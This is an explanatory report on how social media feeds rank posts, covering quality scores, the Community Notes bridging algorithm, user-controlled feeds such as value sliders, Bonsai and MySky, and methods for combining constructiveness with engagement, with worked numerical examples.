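A quality score, or quality proxy, gives a post the same rating for every viewer. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice, and Facebook has used the traffic a website gets independently of Facebook as a sign that people value it. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public evidence on such scores and on the other signals discussed at the workshop. Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents and companies' own statements, so its strength varies.

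| Conclusion | Main public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking makes people use a platform more than date order does. | In 2020, mostly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. | Strong for use, but the ranked feeds also contained many terms besides engagement. |
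| Using quality scores often raises retention in the long run. | Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube had a similar experience. | Moderate, because it rests on two companies and a few quality measures. |
| Posts with high predicted engagement are often of lower quality. | Several internal and academic studies found this, particularly for politics and health. | Fairly strong for those subjects, but not a general rule. |
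| Posts that appeal to a varied audience tend to be better. | An internal Facebook study of comments and Twitter's research on fact-checking notes both point this way. | Suggestive, because both settings are narrow. |
| Ranking by predicted survey answers helps retention. | Several platforms reported a correlation for at least one survey, but had published nothing clear. | Weak in 2024, and only slightly stronger since Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test. |

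The YouTube case shows why test length matters. When the company demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks. After three months, it had risen above the level in the comparison group. A team that stopped the test at three weeks would probably have dropped the change.

It's difficult to tell whether quality and engagement conflict. Suppose a post can get into the feed either because it is good or because people are likely to click on it. The poor posts in the feed will then mostly be clickable, because posts that are neither good nor clickable are left out. Quality and clicks will appear to conflict even if they are unrelated in the full pool of posts. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can have the opposite effect and make quality and engagement seem more compatible than they are. Switching to date order increased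 views of untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook in 2020, but the ranked feed it replaced had quality scores built into it.

Surveys about single items have a practical advantage over broader ones because their results respond to changes in ranking. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with the old feed after six months, and found no difference in general well-being. So better ratings for individual videos don't necessarily mean that users' lives have improved.

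### Approval from both sides

An average of survey answers or likes favours whatever the largest group of users enjoys. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, proposed rewarding posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. An article about immigration that helps opposing sides understand each other should rank above one that doesn't, even if the other would keep people ranting for longer. Like Clementson, Ovadya is mainly concerned with what people produce, since attention brings politicians and journalists money and power.

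In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe a signal they call "diverse approval", which a post has when people who would normally disagree with its author approve of it. The rationale is that such approval often indicates accuracy and good faith, and may also lead onlookers to reconsider their views.

Suppose 100 people rate some posts about the bus cuts. Eighty of them support the council and 20 oppose it.

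| Post | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Approval among all 100 | Average of the two group rates | Product of the two group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% | 0.09 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |
| C | 100% | 40% | 88% | 70% | 0.40 |

Post A has higher overall approval than post B, 74 per cent to 65, because 72 of the 74 people who approve of it belong to the majority. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates ranks post B higher instead, since a low rate in either group lowers the product. A post that nobody in one group approves of scores zero.

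Post C is a harder case because it is more popular than B overall and still wins if the two groups count equally. B wins only on the product, which puts more weight on the less satisfied group. So a designer who counts both groups still has to decide how much support from one can make up for a lack of it from the other. The result is also fragile, since if one of the 20 opponents stopped approving of B, its product would fall to 0.39 and C would overtake it.

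Some platforms have tried versions of cross-group approval. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, gives more visibility to posts that get high ratings from users who have previously disagreed, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The institute also includes the video platform Dailymotion, which in 2023 began mixing in videos with a different opinion on subjects a user enjoys. Dailymotion's approach exposes people to other views but doesn't check whether anyone on the other side approves. The model from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes closer, because it estimated whether both parties would value a post.

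### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-documented use of diverse approval is Community Notes, which Twitter launched in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A note appears below the post only if it scores well enough. The system ranks only notes, but its method would also work for ranking posts in a feed.

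Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency. Someone who likes nearly every note has a high value.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's, each a single number that can be positive or negative. If both have the same sign, their product raises the prediction, and if the signs differ it lowers it.
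- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, meaning the helpfulness left over once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The software uses only the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. It adjusts the model's numbers until the predicted ratings are close to the actual ones. This gives similar viewpoint scores to people who tend to like the same notes. *Community Notes by X* describes the result as an ideological spectrum.

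Suppose A, B and C are notes instead of posts. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *μ* be 0.2, let all raters be equally lenient, and put the 80 raters in the majority at viewpoint +1 and the 20 in the minority at −1. For note A, the majority's ratings give 0.2 + *i* + *f* = 0.9 and the minority's give 0.2 + *i* − *f* = 0.1, so the intercept *i* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.4. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear, and a note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful.

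| Note | Intercept | Viewpoint | Shown to readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |
| D, rated only by the majority, with 90% approval | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |

In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two group rates minus *μ*, so C scores higher than B, which it does not under the product rule.

Note D shows why a note needs raters from both sides. Ratings from one side determine only that the intercept *i* and the viewpoint *f* must add up to 0.7, not how to divide it between them. Twitter's researchers settled such cases by adding a penalty for large numbers, 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Putting the whole 0.7 into the intercept would give a penalty of about 0.07. The penalty is smallest, about 0.01, when five sixths of the 0.7 goes into the viewpoint. The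 algorithm therefore attributes most of a note's popularity with one side to partisanship unless raters from the other side also find it helpful.

The software also ran the calculation twice. After the first round, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who had written poorly rated notes. This removed about half the raters. The filter keeps out careless or hostile raters, but it could also exclude someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

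### Do the notes work?

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on users outside the programme. They randomly chose whether people saw a misleading tweet alone or with its note, then asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In an April 2022 survey of almost 16,000 people, those who saw a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree. The share who strongly disagreed was 44 per cent with the note, compared with 29 per cent without it. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

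An earlier survey, in December 2021, compared the algorithm with a simple rule that accepted any note with at least 84 per cent helpful ratings. Notes chosen by the simple rule reduced agreement by 22 per cent, and notes chosen by the algorithm reduced it by 41 per cent. Republicans found the algorithm's notes more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about three. But the researchers used this survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates, which tends to overstate the performance of the one chosen. The April estimate of 26 per cent is safer, though it may be low because that survey included notes that scored just below the threshold.

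In a separate experiment during normal Twitter use, people who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet those posts. These figures cover only people who reached a post after its note appeared, so they don't measure how far the claim had already spread.

The survey results also depended on how the question was worded. The notes had no significant effect when the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

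### Each side has a veto

Counting both sides makes it harder for one camp to push its own notes through, but easier for it to block a note. In the simplified example, note B loses its place if three of the 20 minority raters turn against it, which lowers its intercept from 0.45 to 0.375. Twelve of the 80 majority raters would have to switch in its favour to offset them.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a possible case of manipulated ratings. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other.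 The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers changed the note's status, since ordinary raters could have done so too. Still, a platform that relies on diverse approval should look for sudden waves of ratings and may need to limit the influence of late raters.

Manipulation matters more as the method spreads. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) call Community Notes the first large-scale moderation programme of its kind and observe that other platforms are adopting the model. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, that consensus does not require a fixed number of ratings. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), consensus depends on who rates a note and how many of the raters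 who agree on it usually disagree.

The Oversight Board later listed factors for Meta to weigh before expanding Community Notes to other countries, including safeguards where governments are repressive. Critics of those governments may not dare to rate notes, so the software could find agreement only because one side is missing.

### Objections to ranking by diverse approval

If 95 per cent of both camps approve of the puppy photo, the product of its approval rates is 0.90, more than twice that of post B, and a feed that ranks by this number alone will fill up with pet photos. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest adding other signals that favour depth. A designer can also compare posts only with others on the same topic, such as the bus cuts. Community Notes largely avoids the problem because a note has to be a helpful reply to a particular misleading post.

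Diverse approval also depends on how the software groups people. Suppose 90 per cent of each party's supporters drive and the rest take the bus. If a post mocking bus passengers pleases 70 per cent of the drivers in each party and none of the passengers, its approval rate is 63 per cent in both parties. Multiplying the two parties' rates gives a score of 0.40, so the post seems to bridge the parties, but multiplying the rates for drivers and passengers gives zero.

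One answer is to model more than one divide. Polis, a tool for large public consultations, sorts participants into two to five groups based on how they vote. Wojcik and colleagues tried giving each rater a second viewpoint number, but this cut the average prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one. That was reasonable with so few ratings, but a second divide can be important even if modeling it improves the average only slightly. Bus passengers are a tenth of the town, so the software's predictions could be badly wrong for them and still be accurate on average.

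Both sides can also be wrong together. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a minority that the left and the right share. A false rumour about the refugee shelter could win approval from supporters of every party, and the people it harms may be too few to lower its score. Conversely, an accurate note that one side can't stand will never appear. Wojcik and colleagues' surveys suggest that diverse approval did select informative notes on Twitter, where raters were judging corrections and had agreed to do so carefully. Likes in an ordinary feed give less reason for confidence. A platform that uses likes would need a separate check for false claims and attacks on groups, which a high approval score could not overrule.

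Some critics reject the goal itself. Clyde (2022) responded to an early version of Ovadya's proposal with *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Part of the worry concerns protest, since a movement that challenges the majority will seldom have its approval at first. Ovadya replies that representative assemblies of the people affected should decide what a feed rewards, but a minority would be outnumbered there too.

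Reducing hostility can also have side effects. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest occasionally asking users to rate how warmly they feel toward each party, on a "feeling thermometer", and crediting the posts they have just seen if the gap between the ratings has narrowed. But they also cite a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party and more supportive of political violence. A ranking system based only on these ratings would have promoted that intervention.

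## Letting users state what they want from a feed

A platform can survey a few users about a few posts and use a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered. It can also let each user describe the feed she wants and rank posts accordingly. Dana could ask for fewer jibes about politics instead of relying on the system to infer this from her taps. The controls available in 2026 range from lists of topics to open text boxes and differ in what they let her ask for.

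| Control | What Dana could ask for | What she could not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Topic list | More posts about the town budget | Budget posts that explain instead of mock |
| Value sliders | More posts that express caring | Caring posts, but only when they concern the budget |
| Balance between engagement and constructiveness | A more constructive feed | Her own definition of "constructive" |
| Plain-language instructions | "Explain the bus cuts and leave out the insults" | Anything she can't put into words, or that the software has no data on |

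### Topic controls on the large platforms

Instagram's Your Algorithm control shows users a list of the topics the app has inferred from their activity and lets them edit it. The company tested the control on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a statement reposted by the Civic Tech Field Guide that language models made this possible. Ranking systems match posts to people using lists of numbers that users can't read. A language model can label a cluster of similar posts, for example as "men's fashion", so people can see and correct the interests the system has inferred for them.

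Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can say what they want from their feed by starting a public post with "Dear Algo". Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of a user asking to see less about a TV show she hasn't caught up on. According to Сизов's *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (2026), since June users have also been able to make requests privately and choose whether they last one, three or seven days. Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) describes a chatbot box that Facebook added in October, which may ask follow-up questions when someone taps "interested" or "not interested".

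The companies also decide what users can't change. Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* says users can't ask Instagram's control for more posts from accounts they follow, and Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* adds that they can't ask for fewer ads. The first limit is odd, because Mosseri has said that following accounts used to give people a meaningful way to shape their feeds but stopped working once recommendations took over.

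### Topic and purpose

A topic is what a post is about, while a purpose is what reading it should achieve. If Dana adds "town budget" to her topics, both the explainer and the jibe qualify, and the system still has to rank them, probably by predicted engagement. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes ranking items by how likely a user is to like or save them, with the topic control as an additional option. Under X's 2023 weights the jibe ranked above the explainer, so asking a feed with similar weights for more about the budget could bring Dana more jibes.

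Some controls let users specify slightly more than topic. Threads users can ask for less stressful news, and Mosseri says that Instagram users will eventually choose "moods, vibes, or content types", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. Dana could also type "help me understand the budget" into Facebook's box. She would have trouble telling whether the ranking then favoured explanations or just matched the word "budget", though she could count the jibes in her feed before and after the request.

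### Sliders for basic values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a user control based on the 19 basic values in Schwartz's scheme rather than on topic. Epstein and colleagues used the same values to audit X. OpenAI's GPT-4o uses a post's text, images and links to score it on each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).

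The researchers checked these scores on 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's scores differed from the average of the other raters' by 1.07.

The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software then ranks posts by a weighted sum of their value scores, whereas X's value model uses a weighted sum of predicted actions. Suppose Dana sets caring to 1, equality to 0.5 and pleasure to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. The scores in the table are invented.

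| Post | Caring | Equality | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who takes the bus to dialysis | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Photo of a neighbour's puppy | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Explainer on the budget vote | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jibe at voters of the other party | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 |

The puppy and the explainer tie, so the software keeps the platform's original order. If engagement ranking put the puppy first, it stays first.

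One weakness of the scale is that posts unrelated to a value and posts that attack it both get 0. A cruel post about bus passengers and a weather forecast both get 0 for caring, so Dana's caring slider can lift kind posts but can't push cruel ones below neutral ones.

### Can people recognize the feed they asked for?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments with American users of X. In March 2025, 141 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Software then took posts from each person's own For You feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw the top twenty posts next to the top twenty in X's order, both unlabeled, and had to say which feed contained more of the value. They did this four times, each with a different value.

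They chose correctly in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was 90 per cent for caring but only 47 per cent for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people), so that slider may have no noticeable effect.

In July 2025, 250 other people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. Those who moved only one slider went on to recognize their feed in 73 per cent of trials, compared with about 62 per cent for those who moved more. In their main analysis, the researchers tested whether recognition declined steadily with each extra slider and found no statistically significant decline. They compared one slider with several only after seeing the results, so that difference needs confirming.

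The 47 people who had all 19 sliders produced 188 re-ranked feeds. The researchers compared each feed with X's order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The average was 0.06, so the re-ranked feeds agreed with X's order on about 53 per cent of pairs. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

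Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see, but the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. X had already picked every post in the pool for that particular user, so engagement ranking had already heavily shaped the pool before the comparison began. Sliders set at random would probably also give a correlation near zero. The result does show that the sliders change a feed thoroughly, but the recognition task didn't measure whether people would rather read the new feed.

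People appear to have set the sliders deliberately. For 94 per cent of the 47 participants, the settings correlated positively with their questionnaire answers, although the average correlation was a modest 0.39. Their new feeds gained most in posts about tolerance, nature and other people's welfare. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's own order. Epstein and colleagues found that X promoted tradition and security, but they measured which posts from followed accounts X boosted, while this study measured how prominent each value was in the feed.

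### A library of 78 values

The explainer did badly in Dana's feed partly because none of Schwartz's values is about being informative. *Alexandria* offers a longer list. Its designers collected 145 values from six sources, three from psychology and three about social media or recommenders, including the list by Stray and colleagues. They dropped values that a reader can't judge from a single post, which left 111. They then merged values that usually appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

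The researchers dropped the value "diversity of content" because variety is a property of a whole feed rather than a single post. A user can therefore ask Alexandria for tolerant posts but not for a mix of opinions.

Alexandria runs as a browser extension on X. It collects about 70 posts from the For You feed, has a language model score each post 0, 1 or 2 on each value the user has chosen, and sorts the posts by the weighted sum of their scores. This takes five to ten seconds. In a check on 12 values, the model agreed with human raters on whether a value was present 81 per cent of the time, with a range from 69 to 100 per cent.

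The researchers first interviewed 12 people who tried a single list of values and then the full library. Ten preferred the library. One participant's first settings brought in a lot of politics, so the participant worked backwards to find which values to turn down.

In a larger experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds, 44 of them with the full library and the rest with one of the six lists. People who had the library gave "equality" an average weight of 0.07, compared with 0.50 among those who had only the list it came from. The researchers suggest that people with more choice replaced equality with more specific values, such as tolerance or compassion. Participants with a single list also named values they wanted but didn't have, and the library contained a match for 55 of the 84 answers.

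The most widely used value was "knowledge, informativeness", which 89 per cent of the full-library group adjusted. But the extension had shown everyone that value and four others on its opening screen. One of the others was "collectivism", which 43 per cent turned down, the same share as turned down spam. It seems unlikely that so many people already objected to collectivism before they used the extension. The researchers acknowledge that the opening screen may influence what users explore, so even a tool built to give people choices can steer them towards some.

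### Describing a feed in plain language

No list covers everything people might want. El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, let users of Bluesky describe a feed in their own words. The software then builds it in four modules:

1. **Planning.** A language model turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit all of it.
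2. **Sourcing.** The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and checks for new ones every half hour.
3. **Curating.** GPT-4o compares each post with the user's instructions and scores it from 0 to 10. Posts that score 0 disappear.
4. **Ranking.** The software sorts the remaining posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity. Each post earns points for its place in each order, and a preset chosen by the user, such as "Focused" or "Trending", determines how much each order counts.

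Popularity here means likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies. Bonsai doesn't predict what Dana will click on, but if a user picks "Trending", other people's reactions still affect that user's feed.

Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in July and August 2025 and built 36 feeds. In 15 of the feeds, they asked the software to leave something out or show less of it. One participant wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content". Another had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics. Bonsai let that person read researchers' posts about their work without seeing their political posts, which blocking accounts could not have done.

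Some participants also enjoyed being able to like a post without affecting their recommendations. On an engagement-ranked feed, a like both sends a message to the author and changes what the feed shows the user, so people who know this hold back from liking posts.

To check the feeds, the researchers had annotators compare a sample of posts with the users' instructions. The annotators judged 70 per cent of the posts relevant and said that 7 per cent should have been excluded.

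### How much effort it took

Writing the first description was easy, and one experienced feed builder got in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. Improving the feed took more work, and one participant, though pleased with the result, told the researchers, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". Four participants did that work and thought it worthwhile. Five settled for their first feed with few changes. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one.

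Some wishes were hard to put into words. One participant struggled to describe the sense of humour they wanted a feed to match, and others would have preferred to point to examples. Another asked for posts by people living nearby, and Bonsai produced a feed even though it had no location data. It would have been more useful to tell the user that it couldn't do this. One person wanted to see less of a political conflict but felt it was wrong to write that down, since other people had to live through it.

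All but one of the participants were academics, and they had volunteered to try a new kind of feed on a network that already offers custom ones. Even so, more than half either settled for the first result or were disappointed by it, so most people on Instagram will probably do less to customize their feeds. El Malki and colleagues add that running a large language model on every post would be too slow and expensive for a big platform, so cheaper models would have to do most of the ranking.

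### MySky

MySky gives users control over a feed's purpose outside a research study, and anyone with a Bluesky account can use it. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). It draws on posts from accounts users follow, posts those accounts have liked, posts by authors or on topics they have engaged with before, and posts popular elsewhere on the network. Users can adjust these sources.

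The system predicts how engaging each post will be and scores its constructiveness using Jigsaw's attributes. Users set the balance between the two with a slider. Unlike Instagram's topic list, the slider lets Dana keep reading about the budget while changing what kind of budget post comes first. A feature called "Why Am I Seeing This?" explains why a post appeared. Bonsai's users had also wanted such explanations.

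By the end of August 2026, more than 60,000 people were using MySky, far more than took part in any of these studies. But these users chose to look for a different feed, and the total doesn't show how many have moved the slider or in which direction. The slider also applies the same definition of "constructive" to everyone. Tech and Social Cohesion imagines later versions that would let users ask, for example, to keep the politics but see less outrage.

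### Do people use the controls?

Columnists who follow the industry expect few people to use these controls. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* predicts that most people won't use Your Algorithm, even though they say they want more control, and compares it with earlier privacy and security settings. Hutchinson expects the same of the version for the main feed, and adds that just having the option seems to reduce complaints.

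These are predictions, but they fit the low use of controls that Stray and colleagues reported and the number of X users that Gauthier and colleagues found on the default feed. The slider experiments can't show how many people would choose to use sliders, because the researchers paid participants to use them.

Because few people use these controls, the default setting has a large effect on what users see overall. Suppose all users see the same number of hostile posts, and 4 per cent turn on an option that halves the number they see. The total falls by 2 per cent. A new default that removed a tenth of hostile posts for the other 96 per cent would reduce the total by 9.6 per cent, almost five times as much. Designers who want to change what the whole user base reads should therefore spend more time on the default than on the settings page.

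A platform could also set each user's default from their answers to a questionnaire about their values. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' first experiment, such a questionnaire produced a ranking without users adjusting any sliders. But few people will answer 57 questions to join a social network, and people's values correlated only modestly with their slider settings, which suggests that values are an imperfect guide to what people want to read.

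Companies have mixed reasons for offering controls. Mosseri says that giving people more say is in Instagram's interest, and EMARKETER suggests that people could spend more time on feeds that better fit their interests. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to rarely used features to justify leaving the rest of its ranking unchanged. A platform could address this concern by publishing how many people change a setting and how much their feeds then change.

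### Do the controls work?

People often complain that older feed controls don't work. One of Alexandria's interviewees found that the effect of tapping "not interested" wore off, and two of Bonsai's participants said that asking X or Bluesky for less of something made no difference. Another participant was satisfied with the same kind of button on Twitter. These are only four people, so their accounts mainly show that experiences differ.

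The studies of newer tools give better evidence that software can follow instructions. Bonsai mostly found relevant posts, and people recognized their value-ranked feeds more often than chance. But both tools ranked posts directly by the user's instructions, whereas Instagram and Facebook have to weigh an instruction against predictions based on years of behaviour. If Dana asks for fewer jibes and then replies to the next one, the system has two conflicting signals, and the company decides which takes priority. Outside researchers could test the effect of an instruction by giving it to some accounts but not to similar ones, then comparing their feeds over several weeks.

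### When users ask for the wrong thing

Giving users exactly what they ask for can also make their feeds more one-sided, as in Milli and colleagues' re-ranking of tweets. Values differ between left and right, so someone who turns up "tradition" or "equality" may be choosing a political side without meaning to. Alexandria's library also includes "offensive content or behaviour", which most people would turn down but a user could turn up.

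In the studies, people mostly chose well, asking for wisdom, usefulness and care for others. But they knew researchers were recording their choices, which they made in a single short session. People may choose differently when they use a slider alone and in a bad mood.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can adjust a value, for example to within a certain percentile of all users. Dana could then turn tradition down as far as most people do, but she couldn't mute it. Because the limit depends on what other users choose, it would be loosest where it is needed most, among users who mostly want to shut the other side out.

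Limits of this kind don't protect people outside the feed. During the riots of 2024, a user might have asked for every post about a particular refugee shelter. Moderators can remove threats and a platform can demote false rumours before the user's instructions apply, but some remaining posts, such as a photo showing which street the shelter is on, would be true and break no rule. A volunteer bringing blankets and a man planning to set fire to the building could type the same request, and a system that follows instructions faithfully would help both equally.

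## Combining constructiveness with engagement in one ranking

A platform can score each post for constructiveness using a classifier, a survey or the user's own instructions. It also predicts how much engagement each post will get, and must combine the two numbers to rank the posts. *Sample-Rank* (2020) lists several ways to pursue more than one goal, including adding the goals in a weighted sum, maximizing one while setting limits on the others, and adjusting a finished list. Constructive feeds usually use a weighted term, a penalty, a minimum share or a hard cut-off.

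### Adding a weighted term

In a weighted sum, each post's score is:

Score = (1 − *w*) × engagement + *w* × constructiveness

The feed ranks by engagement alone when *w* is 0 and by constructiveness alone when *w* is 1. The table applies the formula to four invented posts about Dana's town budget.

| Post | Engagement | Constructiveness | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.35 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
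| Insult thread | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.900 (1st) | 0.660 (1st) | 0.620 (2nd) | 0.500 (4th) |
| Joke | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.750 (2nd) | 0.645 (2nd) | 0.628 (1st) | 0.575 (3rd) |
| Local news | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.550 (3rd) | 0.595 (3rd) | 0.603 (4th) | 0.625 (2nd) |
| Personal story from across a divide | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.450 (4th) | 0.585 (4th) | 0.608 (3rd) | 0.675 (1st) |

Raising *w* from 0 to 0.3 changes nothing Dana would notice. The joke takes the top spot from the insult thread at 0.333, and the personal story takes it from the joke at 0.375. By 0.5 the whole order has reversed. A team that tried only 0.3 might conclude that its constructiveness scores were useless.

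Small errors can also change the ranking when scores are this close. At 0.35, the joke leads by less than 0.01. If the classifier gave the insult thread 0.13 for constructiveness instead of 0.10, the thread would rank first again.

According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), the weighted sum is the most common approach in practice. It fits easily into an existing value model, and a company can change a weight within days. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook did this after the 2020 US election. Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers normally played a minor part in the ranking, but when false claims about the vote spread, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to give the scores more weight. This made publishers such as CNN and NPR more visible and hyperpartisan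 pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but an executive said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

A weighted sum lets enough engagement make up for any amount of hostility, which is why the insult thread still wins at 0.3. People can also game the formula. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Facebook once counted a comment as 15 likes even if it was a single full stop, and people exploited this to push posts up the feed. A feed that rewarded curiosity would probably attract pointless questions. The weights also need upkeep. Wu et al. (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that they often had to search for new weights when they used fixed ones.

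### Multiplying by a penalty

A penalty affects only the posts that a classifier flags. If the platform halves the insult thread's engagement score, the thread drops from 0.90 to 0.45 and ties with the personal story for last place, while the other posts keep their order. This suits a team that trusts its classifier to recognize insults but not to rank everything else. The penalty can also vary with the evidence, and according to *Types of Content We Demote*, Meta may adjust a demotion based on the author's record of breaking rules and the degree of confidence.

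Halving a post's score reliably moves it down only if scores fall within a limited range above zero. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that the company's post scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but Merrill and Oremus report that a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a harmful post at the top. Halving a negative score moves the post up, since −0.4 becomes −0.2. Moving flagged posts down by a fixed number of places avoids both problems.

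Facebook also had trouble deciding how strong a penalty should be. It trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. People then opened the app less often, so the team tried a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. Roose and colleagues report that the company approved this version, although it left more objectionable posts in the feed.

A penalty on a whole topic is even cruder. After the Capitol riot of January 2021, Facebook began limiting political content and later demoted all posts on "sensitive" topics more harshly. Views of publishers such as CNN and Fox News fell and complaints about misinformation grew, according to The Washington Times (2023), and an internal analysis found that heavy demotions would have a "high and inefficient cost". Such a rule would demote the local news in Dana's feed along with the insult thread.

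### Reserving a share or setting a cut-off

A quota guarantees constructive posts some space. Suppose one of Dana's first two posts must score at least 0.70 for constructiveness. The local news moves up to second place. The insult thread stays first, but it can't push the news out however much engagement it attracts. When good posts are scarce, a quota will promote ones that barely qualify. If the rule covers the first 50 posts instead of the first two, the software may meet it by placing constructive posts near the bottom, where Dana never looks.

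A hard cut-off removes every post below a set level of constructiveness and ranks the rest by engagement.

| Lowest constructiveness allowed | What Dana sees, in order |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | Joke, local news, personal story |
| 0.50 | Local news, personal story |
| 0.80 | Personal story |

The rule is easy to explain, and it excludes any post below the cut-off, however high its engagement. But it treats nearly identical scores very differently. The joke is Dana's top post when the cut-off is 0.40, but raising the cut-off to 0.41 removes it.

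Engagement still decides the order of posts that pass the cut-off, which favours those that only just pass. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, Shiffman quotes Zuckerberg's account of Facebook research suggesting that posts get more engagement as they approach the limit of what the company allows, wherever that limit is. A stricter cut-off may therefore just change which borderline posts do best.

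Cut-offs make more sense for choosing posts to add to a feed, because users won't miss a rejected post they wouldn't have seen anyway. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one team added posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. According to Stray and colleagues, the team required these posts to score below 0.1 for adult content and below 0.66 for outrage bait, on a scale from 0 to 1.

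### Putting the scores on one scale

A weight of 0.5 gives engagement and constructiveness equal influence only if the two scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose a more cautious classifier gives the four posts constructiveness scores of 0.46, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.54. The posts are in the same order of constructiveness as before, but at *w* = 0.5 the insult thread has the highest combined score, 0.68, and it stays first until *w* reaches 0.83.

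The usual solution is to standardize both scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation:

Standardized score = (score − average) / standard deviation

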